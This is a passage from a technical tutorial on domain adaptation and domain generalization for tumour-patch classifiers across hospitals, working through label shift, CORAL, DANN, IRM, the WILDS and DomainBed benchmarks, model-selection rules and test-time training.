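so $q$ is 10%. With 50% tumour in the source, tumour patches get the weight 0.2 and normal ones 1.8. With more classes the same calculation uses the classifier's whole table of confusions, and the researchers fit the weights by least squares because solving the equations directly is unstable on small samples. The "if" matters a great deal here. A hospital with no tumours at all, whose stain raised the false alarms to 18%, would produce the same 18%.

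### Matching features

Most deep-learning methods try to learn features, the numbers a network computes from an image before classifying it, that have the same distribution at D as at A, B and C. When there are no data from D, the same techniques can match the feature distributions of A, B and C with one another.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches the means and covariances of the features. With a single feature, this means its mean and variance. Let the source have mean 0.2 and variance 0.04, and D mean 0.5 and variance 0.09. The standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.3, so the map that gives source values D's mean and variance is

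$$z' = 0.5 + \frac{0.3}{0.2}(z-0.2) = 1.5z + 0.2.$$

A source value of 0.4, one standard deviation above the source mean, becomes 0.8, one standard deviation above D's mean. In a deep network, the mismatch is added to the training loss as a penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the means and between the variances, it is $(0.2-0.5)^2 + (0.04-0.09)^2 = 0.0925$ here. Training changes the features to reduce this penalty while keeping the source classifications accurate.

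This is the right correction if D's scanner merely stretches and shifts the feature. But the same means and variances would also arise if normal patches had a value of about 0.13 and tumour patches about 0.74 at every hospital, and 12% of source patches and 61% of D's contained tumour. In that case, the map moves the source's normal patches to about 0.4 and its tumour patches to about 1.3. A classifier trained on the moved values with its cut-off halfway between them, near 0.85, would call every patch at D normal. Without adaptation, a cut-off halfway between 0.13 and 0.74 would have made no mistakes.

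Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) match more than two moments. A small network, the discriminator, predicts from the features whether a patch came from the source or from D. Training improves the discriminator while changing the features to make it less accurate. It also trains a classifier on the source patches. If the discriminator ends up no better than chance, the divergence in the bound should be small.

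Making the first two terms of the bound small does not guarantee a low target error, because the choice of features can raise $\lambda$. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number $x$ and each label is 0 or 1. In the source, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. In the target, $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain. But if the feature is $x+1$ in the source and $x-1$ in the target, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so the feature distributions match perfectly while the labels are reversed. Any classifier that uses only this feature is right about each value in exactly one domain, so one with no source errors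 is wrong about every target example.

*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the general trade-off, in which making features match better can increase the error that no classifier built on them can remove. The features may keep what is needed to recognize tumours at A, B and C but lose it for D, and according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, the resulting error is unobservable.

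### Why matching fails when prevalence differs

Label shift guarantees this kind of failure. Suppose 50% of source patches and 10% of D's patches contain tumour, and the features have the same distribution in both. The classifier's output depends only on the features, so it flags the same share $r$ of patches in both.

Where a share $\pi$ of patches contain tumour, the flagged share is $r = \pi + \text{false positives} - \text{false negatives}$, with both errors counted as shares of all patches. The error rate is the sum of the two, so it is at least $|r-\pi|$. For the two domains together,

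$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |r-0.5| + |r-0.1| \ge 0.4.$$

A classifier with no source errors must flag half the source patches. With a perfect match, it also flags half the patches at D, where only a tenth contain tumour, so at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. Calling every patch at D normal would be wrong 10% of the time. If the flagged shares differ by $t$, the error rates on the source and at D still sum to at least $0.4-t$.

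Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound for the same situation. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the distance between the label distributions is at least as large as that between the feature distributions, then

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(\text{labels}) - d_{JS}(\text{features})\big)^2.$$

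For prevalences of 50% and 10% with identical features, this bound gives only about 7%, so the direct argument is much stronger. The paper notes that its bound isn't the tightest possible. In the example with the reversed labels, the bound is zero because both domains are half ones and half zeros. Both arguments show that when prevalences differ, better matching and a lower source error eventually mean more errors at D.

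In the experiments, DANN adapted classifiers between three digit image datasets that contain each digit in different proportions. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out other causes.

The remedy is to match D to a reweighted source. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the class weights during training and apply them inside the adversarial loss. The features then only have to agree within each class, tumour with tumour and normal with normal. On four standard benchmarks with fairly balanced classes, this improved on DANN by 1.2 to 2.7 points. When they discarded 70% of the source examples from half the classes, the gains grew to 5.6–9.3 points. On the unbalanced Office-Home benchmark, a network with no adaptation scored 51.3%, plain DANN 51.8%, and the reweighted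 version 57.6%. For each run they reported the best test accuracy at any point in training, to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines as training continues. A hospital without labels can't tell when to stop, so it should expect lower scores.

### Self-training and self-supervised pretraining

In self-training, the developers train a model on A, B and C, use it to label D's patches, and train again as if those pseudo-labels were correct. Versions differ mainly in when the model produces the labels and how the images are altered. The original Pseudo-Label method updates the labels with every batch. FixMatch takes the label from a slightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student also alters the images, but it finishes training a teacher model before using it to produce labels, then trains a student model with those labels.

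This works if the first model is mostly right at D and its mistakes are scattered. A model that relies on stain colour repeats the same mistake, and training it further on its own labels reinforces that mistake.

Self-supervised pretraining initially avoids this risk because it uses no tumour labels, real or guessed. The network first learns from the unlabelled patches through a task whose answers come from the images themselves, and the developers then train it on the labelled source slides. SwAV, for example, trains the network to assign differently cropped and coloured versions of an image to the same cluster. If the versions differ in colour as much as stains do, the features become less sensitive to stain. However, this pretraining does not ensure that the features are useful for finding tumours.

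### WILDS 2.0 in 2021

The first large test of these methods on realistic shifts came from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, which cover wildlife photographs, tissue slides, land use and wealth in satellite images, wheat fields, molecules, online comments and product reviews. The update, known as WILDS 2.0, has four types of domain:

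| Type of domain | Use of its labels | In the tissue dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training | Hospitals A, B and C |
| Validation | Choosing hyperparameters and when to stop | The fourth hospital |
| Target | Final score | Hospital D |
| Extra | It has none | Not present |

Unlabelled training data can come from any of the four types of domain, depending on what people could realistically collect. For each dataset, the experiments used unlabelled data from one type, the target domains where possible. Every method was tuned on the labelled validation domains and never on target labels. This is stricter than reporting the best test score, but it requires labelled data from a domain, such as a hospital, that isn't needed for training.

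The table shows accuracy at D on Camelyon17, the tissue dataset, and accuracy in the worst region on FMoW. In FMoW, a model trained on satellite images from before 2013 classifies land use in later images.

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| ERM with augmentation | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 34.1% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 34.6% |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 33.7% |
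| FixMatch | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 36.3% |
| ERM with true labels for the unlabelled images | – | 58.7% |

Augmentation means altering the training images at random, here including their colours. It adds 11 points on Camelyon17 without any data from D. All the adaptation methods in the table also used it, so the fair baseline for them is 82.0%. SwAV scored 9 points above that baseline, and DANN almost 14 below. SwAV also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0.

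DANN's poor score may partly reflect label shift. Half of the labelled patches are tumour, but unlabelled patches can't be balanced by class, and most tissue on most slides is normal. DANN was therefore probably matching two groups with very different shares of tumour.

On FMoW, the best method using unlabelled images gained 3 points over ERM, while training with the true labels for the same images gained 24. On the other six datasets, no method clearly beat ERM. The unlabelled wildlife camera photographs came from extra locations rather than the target ones, so the methods could not adapt directly to the target locations. SwAV and Noisy Student both depend on altering an input without changing its label, and techniques for doing this are not well developed for text and molecules. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because every method except CORAL beat ERM when the researchers tested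 them on DomainNet, an older benchmark, moving from photographs to sketches.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Scores on the older benchmarks are now very high. *COSMO* (2026), a method that adapts a trained model without access to the source data, reaches 91.4% on VisDA-C, where the source images are synthetic renderings and the target images are photographs, and about 93% on Office-31, a set of office objects. It uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the internet, so it has far more resources than the methods of 2020. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) builds new test domains by redrawing images in different artistic styles. Having many domains makes the average scores more precise, but changes in style, such as from clouds to Chinese painting, are a poor substitute for shifts such as a change of hospital.

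High scores can also depend on target labels, which a real user lacks. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that all the methods in its comparison reported their best target accuracy, as measured with those labels. Using labelled target data to choose among trained models in this way is called oracle selection.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested 13 rules for choosing a model without target labels. One rule is to pick the model with the lowest error on the source data. Others pick the model with the most confident or most varied predictions on the target data. To compare the rules, they trained more than 80,000 models, using ten adaptation methods on brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. The experiments covered eleven shifts, such as from one hospital's X-rays to another's.

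Oracle selection chose models with an average accuracy of 84.5% over the eleven moves. The best rule for each move chose models that averaged 78.2%, and even this overstates how well the rules would do in practice, because identifying the best rule requires target labels. The rules were also inconsistent. In one of the eye-image moves, the same rule ranked the saved versions of one method almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.88) and those of another method in partly reversed order (−0.42). In a brain-scan move, one rule chose a version of an adaptation method with 76.2% accuracy, although it would have chosen an unadapted model with 84.2%.

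Some of the gap to the oracle is probably luck. In the brain-scan transfers, the oracle selected the best of well over a thousand models by their scores on about 100 scans, and the top score in such a selection tends to overstate the model's performance. Luck is a less likely explanation for the largest gap, 10.6 points, which occurred on a much larger set of children's chest X-rays.

A month earlier, the same group had proposed a partial solution in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026). Their procedure has every rule nominate one model from every method, averages the nominees' predictions for each unlabelled image, and deploys the single model that agrees most with the averages. Over seven moves this reached 84.5%, against 81.5% for the best single rule and 90.8% for the oracle. Agreement can't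 correct a mistake that most of the models share, and averaging can do much worse than the best rule. In the larger benchmark, using the averaged predictions directly, instead of selecting a model, gave 55.1% on one X-ray move where the best rule achieved 74.9%.

### Choosing a method and noticing failure

A sensible starting point is ERM with augmentation suited to the known difference, such as random recolouring for differences in staining. It needs no data from D, and every adapted model should beat it. The choice of adaptation method then depends on which assumption the developers can defend.

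| Method | What has to be true at D | Warning sign without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Images keep their labels, and the source contains D's kinds of image | A few source patches carry most of the weight |
| Class weights | Tumour and normal tissue look as they do in the source | The estimated prevalence contradicts D's records |
| CORAL or DANN | Prevalence is similar, and tumours match with tumours | The share of flagged patches drifts towards the source prevalence |
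| Self-training | The first model is mostly right | Pseudo-labels pile up in one class |
| Self-supervised pretraining | The alterations cover the real difference between hospitals | Clusters separate hospitals instead of kinds of tissue |

The WILDS results favour self-supervised pretraining for tissue slides, where there are many unlabelled patches and a known difference in colour. Plain matching is risky for a hospital that screens healthy people, whatever the images look like. For molecules or text, the 2021 evidence gives little reason to expect any of these methods to help.

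Two calculations can reveal a bad model without any labelled patches. One uses the inequality from the label-shift argument. If D's records suggest that 10% of its patches contain tumour and the model flags 35%, at least 25% of the model's answers are wrong. The other compares two models. Each patch has two possible answers, so exactly one model is wrong wherever they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of patches, their error rates sum to at least 30%, and one of them is wrong on at least 15%. Both results are lower limits, because a model can flag the right number of patches but the wrong ones, and two models can make the same mistake. A hospital can repeat both calculations if the model keeps adapting after release.

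If D can get some target labels, the benefit depends on how many. In the larger medical benchmark, Xiong and colleagues also chose models by their accuracy on a few labelled target images. With 5 brain scans, or 1% of the images in the other datasets, the chosen models averaged 74.8%, worse than the best label-free rule. With 25 scans or 5% of the images, they averaged 79.5%. The true benefit is probably a little smaller, because the labelled images also counted towards the final score. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by starting from the models' agreement and then choosing which examples to label.

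To choose between two models, such as the adapted one and plain ERM, pathologists only need to label patches on which the two disagree, since elsewhere both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the models disagree on 30% of patches, and the adapted model is right on 35 of a random sample of 50 of these. Its estimated accuracy advantage is $0.3 \times (0.7 - 0.3)$, or 12 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is about 11.5 points if the patches are independent, so 50 labels are just enough to prefer the adapted model.

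## Domain generalization, with no target data before deployment

Suppose hospital D orders the classifier after the developers have finished it. They trained it on labelled slides from hospitals A, B and C, using domain labels that recorded which hospital each slide came from. They had no data from D, so they couldn't adapt the classifier to D's slides.

There are $n$ source domains, and each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P^d(x,y)$ and a labelled dataset drawn from it. Let $R^d(f)$ be the expected loss of a model $f$ on domain $d$. The developers choose $f$ using only these $n$ datasets, and they want $R^{n+1}(f)$, the expected loss on a new domain, to be low. As the example of the coloured shapes showed, no method can guarantee this if the new domain may differ from the old ones in any way. Methods for domain generalization therefore assume something about how domains are related,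 and there are two main assumptions.

### Two assumptions about new hospitals

One assumption is that hospitals are random draws from a single distribution, and D is the next draw. A sensible aim is then a low average loss over hospitals from this distribution, $\mathbb{E}_d[R^d(f)]$. Each hospital is now one sample, as a patch is in ordinary learning, so the number of hospitals matters more than the number of patches. If a finished model's accuracy at each of three new hospitals counts as one observation, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±78 percentage points for its average accuracy across hospitals, however many patches each hospital supplies.

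The other assumption is that some relation between images and labels is the same at every hospital, while much else may change without limit. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and aims for a low worst-case loss, $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $e$ runs over all possible domains, including unobserved ones. Two or three hospitals might then be enough for training, provided they differ in ways that show which relations are unstable.

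The model with the best average performance across domains may not have the best worst-case performance. If tumours look more purple than normal tissue at nine hospitals out of ten, a model that relies partly on purple will do well on average but poorly at the tenth hospital.

### What the main methods minimize

ERM minimizes the average loss over the source domains, $\frac1n\sum_d R^d(f)$. Pooling the data gives the most weight to the hospital with the most patches. Developers can avoid this by sampling equally from each hospital.

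A low average can hide a bad hospital. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models. One has an error rate of 30% in every domain, and the other has 0% in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM chooses the second model because its average is 25%. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) chooses the first, because it minimizes the loss on the worst source domain:

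$$\min_f \max_{d} R^d(f).$$

Group DRO keeps raising the weight of the domains with the highest loss. If C's labels contain many mistakes, C's loss will stay high whatever the model does, and C will dominate training. Some versions therefore subtract a baseline from each domain's loss. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that a solution of group DRO is a stationary point of some weighted average of the source losses. So group DRO can change the balance between A, B and C, but reweighting won't remove a shortcut that lowers the loss at all three.

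Feature matching adds a penalty for differences between the source domains:

$$\min_f \sum_d R^d(f) + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \mathrm{dist}\big(\phi^d,\phi^{d'}\big),$$

where $\phi^d$ is the distribution of the network's features on domain $d$. CORAL and DANN each supply such a distance. The hope is that features with the same distribution at A, B and C will also have it at D. Matching still does harm if the source hospitals differ in how common tumours are.

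Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires something else to stay the same. It looks for features $\phi$ for which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every source domain at once:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_d R^d(w\circ\phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^d(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } d.$$

With the usual losses, this means that patches with the same features have the same probability of tumour at A, B and C, even if those features are more common at one hospital than at another.

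Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with three variables. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables is $0.09X_1 + 0.91X_2$ in the first domain and $0.05X_1 + 0.95X_2$ in the second. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in both domains. $X_2$ might be set to any value in a new domain, so only the rule that ignores $X_2$ is safe. ERM and group DRO both put most of the weight on $X_2$. Feature matching would reject $X_1$, because its variance differs between the domains.

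The exact IRM problem is hard to solve because it contains another optimization for each domain. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\phi$ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a fixed number $w = 1$:

$$\min_\phi \sum_d \Big[R^d(\phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^d(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

If scaling all the predictions up or down a little would lower the loss at some hospital, the gradient there is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss.

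### Colored MNIST, a test built for IRM

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. In Colored MNIST, a model has to say whether a digit is in the lower half (0 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 9), and each image is red or green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the recipe. The designers flip 25% of the labels at random. They then choose the colour from the resulting label, with exceptions in 20% of cases in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Two simple rules have these accuracies:

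| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Classify by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM learns to use colour, which is right 85% of the time in training. But the odds that colour is right are 4 to 1 in one domain and 9 to 1 in the other, so the right level of confidence differs and no single colour classifier is best in both. The odds for shape are 3 to 1 in both domains, so a shape classifier can satisfy IRM's constraint.

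Whether IRMv1 finds the shape rule depends on $\lambda$. If a model outputs log-odds of $+s$ or $-s$ according to colour, and colour is right with probability $p$, the gradient in the penalty is $s(\sigma(s)-p)$, where $\sigma(s)$ is the probability corresponding to $s$. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives $\sigma(s) = 0.85$ and $s = 1.73$, so the gradients in the two domains are about +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares sum to 0.015. The colour rule's log loss, summed over the two domains, is 0.85, against 1.12 for the shape rule. The colour rule therefore has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty until $\lambda$ reaches about 19. Held-out training data would be a bad guide for choosing $\lambda$, because the colour rule is more accurate there too.

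IRM should beat ERM when a shortcut predicts the label better than the stable cue does, the shortcut's strength varies between the source domains, and it weakens or reverses in the target domain. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both training domains, IRM's penalty could not have distinguished it from shape.

### Where IRM fails

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model with unlimited data from each domain. An image mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. When the mixing is linear and there are more than $d_e$ source domains, solving the IRM problem gives the predictor that uses only the invariant features. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, the solution relies on environmental features,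 and there is a predictor that uses only these features and has a lower training loss than the invariant one.

Colored MNIST meets this threshold because it has two training domains and only one environmental feature. Hospital data probably doesn't meet it with only three hospitals, since stain colour alone can vary in three colour channels, and scanners also differ in sharpness and contrast.

The result is worse for non-linear mixing, which is the realistic case for images. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training domains. On a domain far enough from the training domains, it gives the same answers as ERM for nearly all inputs. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This proves that such a predictor exists, though training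 may not find it, so a low IRM penalty at A, B and C doesn't guarantee good accuracy at an unusual D.

The original theorem about IRM also requires the number of domains to grow with the number of dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues called this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments, but those experiments used synthetic problems with a clear invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, can miss the natural invariance even on very simple problems, and then generalize worse than ERM.

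Invariance may also be the wrong goal. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden confounders, unobserved variables that affect both the inputs and the label. A hospital's mix of patients could be one. In the paper's simulation, $Y$ rises with $X$ inside every domain, but a linear model trained on the pooled data learns that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises. IRM and group DRO made a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics of each domain's $X$ as inputs recovered the right direction. But computing those statistics for D requires a sample of its images at prediction time, which is a different setting from classifying each patch alone.

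### Three rules for choosing a model

Every method has hyperparameters such as $\lambda$, and without labels from D the developers need some other way to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method without a rule for this is incomplete. DomainBed includes three rules:

- Training-domain validation chooses the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from all the source domains. It assumes that the target resembles the pooled sources.
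- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all source domains but one and tests on the one left out, doing this for each domain in turn. The developers pick the hyperparameters with the best average and retrain on everything. This assumes that the target is another draw from the same distribution over domains.
- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the target. It assumes nothing about how the domains are related, but it breaks the setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it one look at the final checkpoint for each choice of hyperparameters, and they say that it is not a valid way to benchmark methods.

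The first two rules can disagree. Suppose one choice of hyperparameters gets 94% on held-out patches from A, B and C, and 88%, 79% and 85% when each hospital is left out in turn. Another gets 92% on the held-out patches, and 87%, 86% and 87% on the left-out hospitals. Training-domain validation picks the first choice, while leave-one-domain-out picks the second because it averages 86.7% on the left-out hospitals, against 84% for the first.

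Leave-one-domain-out validation takes more computing. With 20 sets of hyperparameters and three hospitals, it needs 61 training runs, including the final one, instead of 20. It also selects hyperparameters using models trained on only two hospitals, and the best values for three might be different.

Neither rule makes IRM work on Colored MNIST. A model trained on one of the two training domains and tested on the other does best by using colour. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, change the validation data instead. They train a network to predict the domain from the image and its label, so that it learns features that vary between domains, such as colour. Then they pair each image with one that is similar in these features but has the other label, so that colour no longer predicts the label in the paired data. Training and validating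 on these pairs gave 71.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST, averaged over three choices of test domain, without any target data. The ceiling is 75%, because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random.

### The DomainBed experiments

By 2020, dozens of papers had reported improvements in domain generalization, but they used different networks, datasets and selection rules. In the first version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions and trained 45,900 networks. Two of the datasets are versions of MNIST with coloured or rotated digits. Others include PACS, with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and Terra Incognita, with wildlife photographs from different camera locations. They tried 20 random sets of hyperparameters for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three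 times. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy under training-domain validation, and CORAL, the best specialized method, averaged 67.2%.

The version published in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 trained models. The table shows six of the algorithms, with their average accuracy over all seven datasets and their accuracy on Colored MNIST.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Colored MNIST, training-domain validation | Colored MNIST, oracle |
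|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% | 51.5% | 58.6% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 52.1% | 61.1% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| VREx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% | 51.8% | 67.0% |

VREx, or variance risk extrapolation, penalizes differences between the losses on the source domains.

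The paper is best known for claiming that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. This is true under training-domain validation and oracle selection, but under leave-one-domain-out validation, the published averages put CORAL 1.8 points ahead of ERM. The paper reports that none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant, and it recommends that practitioners use ERM or CORAL.

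Colored MNIST strongly affects how the selection rules compare. DomainBed tests on each of the dataset's three domains in turn. When the domain with reversed colours is among the training domains, the colour correlations nearly cancel, and ERM should learn shape. An ideal ERM would therefore score 75% on each of the other two domains and 10% on the reversed one, an average of 53.3%, close to the measured 51.5%. IRM does no better under training-domain validation, but is ten points ahead of ERM when the oracle chooses the hyperparameters. The 20 candidates included good settings for IRM, but the training data did not show which they were. Colored MNIST also accounts for about 2.1 of the 3.4 points that ERM loses on average under leave-one-domain-out. The study is therefore weaker evidence against using leave-one-domain-out for hospitals than the averages suggest.

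ERM beat older published results partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a 50-layer network, while some of the earlier papers had used 18 layers. In their comparison, the larger network added 3.7 points, more than any algorithm added to ERM. They warned that a negative result holds only for the conditions of the experiment. Many of the algorithms behave almost like ERM when their penalty is set close to zero, which partly explains why the scores are so similar.

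### Later methods and the evidence that ERM can be beaten

Several of the most successful later methods change how the network trains instead of comparing the source domains. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) names two, SWAD and MIRO, that set records on DomainBed. SWAD averages the network's weights over many steps of one training run. The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. MIRO regularizes fine-tuning with a penalty for losing information that the pretrained model's features contained. Neither method needs domain labels, such as which hospital a slide came from. ERM++, a more carefully tuned ERM, outperformed both the older ERM baselines and the recent specialized methods on DomainBed, according to its developers.

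Small gains on these benchmarks are hard to interpret because reported scores for the baseline, ERM, vary between papers. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 86.4% on PACS for SAGM and 83.8% for ERM, a lead of 2.6 points. The lead would be 0.9 points against the 85.5% that ERM reached in the published DomainBed study. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives a more extreme example on Terra Incognita. Scores copied from earlier papers were 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for a variant called IB-ERM, but the researchers got 49.0% and 50.3% when they ran both themselves, which reduced the lead from about ten points to about one. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing each trained model on several unseen domains, which would also make it harder to tune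 a method to one of them.

Recent results on data other than ordinary photographs are mixed. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no training objective beat ERM significantly in either of two test designs. ERM++ had the largest average gain, at 0.8 points.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on inputs that combine several signals, such as video with sound. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM and that no method is best everywhere. Their multi-source results look more favourable, since one method, MOOSA, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and signals. The gain was 1 point for recognizing sentiment, 2 to 6 for recognizing actions, and 8 for diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against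 69.9%). A model trained on the target domain itself reached 99.9% on motor faults, so a large gap remains. MOOSA gives the network extra training tasks, such as reconstructing one signal from another, which suit data with several signals, but a stained slide offers only one image.

Theory explains more clearly when pooled ERM must underperform. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, assume that domains are random draws. If one classifier is best in every domain, no information about the domain can improve on the best pooled classifier. They think most image benchmarks are of this kind, which would explain why ERM is so hard to beat on them. If the correct label for an input depends on the domain, pooled ERM has an error that no training method can remove.

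Suppose half of all hospitals mark very small clusters of tumour cells as tumour, the other half don't, and 4% of patches contain such a cluster. A model given only the patch has to follow one rule everywhere, so it will be wrong on 4% of patches at half of the hospitals, or 2% on average. A model also given the hospital's rule can avoid these errors. Zhu and colleagues prove a general lower bound of $\gamma\epsilon/2$ on the benefit of such information. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest margin by which the best label beats the second best, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that two randomly drawn domain descriptions call for different labels on the same input. In the hospital example, $\gamma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, so the lower bound is 1 percentage point, while the actual benefit is 2.

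In these experiments, the model received a description of the domain along with each input. For sentences labelled by people who often disagreed, adding each annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. The gain is surprisingly large for facts such as age and region, and it may not carry over to other data. For Amazon reviews, where all the test reviewers were new to the model, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%.

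The Amazon model needs unlabelled text from the target, but a description of a domain can also come from general knowledge. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes each domain by numbers such as the season and the level of economic development, and uses them to predict the weights of a model for an unseen domain.

### A procedure for hospital D

1. Ask D for facts, even if it can't send slides. Its stain, its scanner, the share of patients with tumours and its rule for very small clusters are all useful. If the labelling rule differs, the developers should train a model for that rule or give the model the rule as an input, because no choice of objective will fix the difference.

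2. Train a strong ERM model first. Use a large pretrained network, sample equally from A, B and C, recolour the patches at random, and average the weights over the later part of training.

3. Leave out one hospital at a time and write down all three accuracies, not only their average. A large drop at one hospital is a reason to look at its slides. If D is a draw from the same distribution as the others and the scores are comparable, D has roughly a one in four chance of doing worse than the worst of the three. Reducing that to one in twenty would take 19 source hospitals.

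4. Try another method only for a specific reason. Group DRO is worth testing if one hospital lags behind and its labels are reliable. CORAL is reasonable if tumours are about equally common at all three. IRM needs a known shortcut whose strength differs between the hospitals, such as ink marks that pathologists put on 80% of tumours at one and 90% at another. Masking the ink would be simpler.

5. Compare each candidate with ERM on the left-out hospitals, with the same number of hyperparameter trials and several random seeds. With five runs per method and as much variation between seeds as in the hospital benchmark (a standard deviation of 6.4 points), the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gain of 3 points would mean little. When the results are this close, keep ERM.

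6. Retrain the chosen method on all three hospitals and fix the model before anyone looks at labels from D. Give D the lowest of the three left-out accuracies along with the average, and ask its pathologists to check the first few hundred patches independently.

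## Test-time training and adaptation on unlabelled deployment data

Once hospital D starts using the classifier, its slides show the stain, scanner and mix of tissue that the developers had to guess. The slides have no labels, but the model can still learn from them through test-time adaptation. It uses much the same signals as domain adaptation, but the model must classify each slide soon after it arrives.

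Test-time training requires developers to add a label-free auxiliary task to the original training, while fully test-time adaptation can start from any suitable trained model.

After each prediction, some methods restore the original weights, so the model adapts to every input from the same starting point. Others keep the update and build on it, which lets the model learn more about D but also lets errors in earlier updates affect later ones.

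| | Starts afresh each time | Keeps the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary task in development | Standard test-time training | Online test-time training |
| Any suitable trained model | New normalization statistics for each batch | Tent |

### Learning from a single image

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a network whose early layers feed two branches. One branch recognizes the object. The other predicts whether someone has turned the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In development, both branches train on the same images, and the two losses are simply added:

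$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_e,\theta_m) + l_s(x_i;\theta_e,\theta_s)\,\big].$$

Here $\theta_e$ stands for the shared layers, $\theta_m$ for the recognition branch and $\theta_s$ for the rotation branch. Only the first loss needs the label $y_i$. When a new image arrives in deployment, the procedure is:

1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, and turn them by known angles.
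2. Take ten gradient steps that reduce the rotation loss by changing the shared layers. The recognition branch stays as it was.
3. Classify the image with the changed shared layers and the old recognition branch.
4. Discard the change and go back to the original weights.

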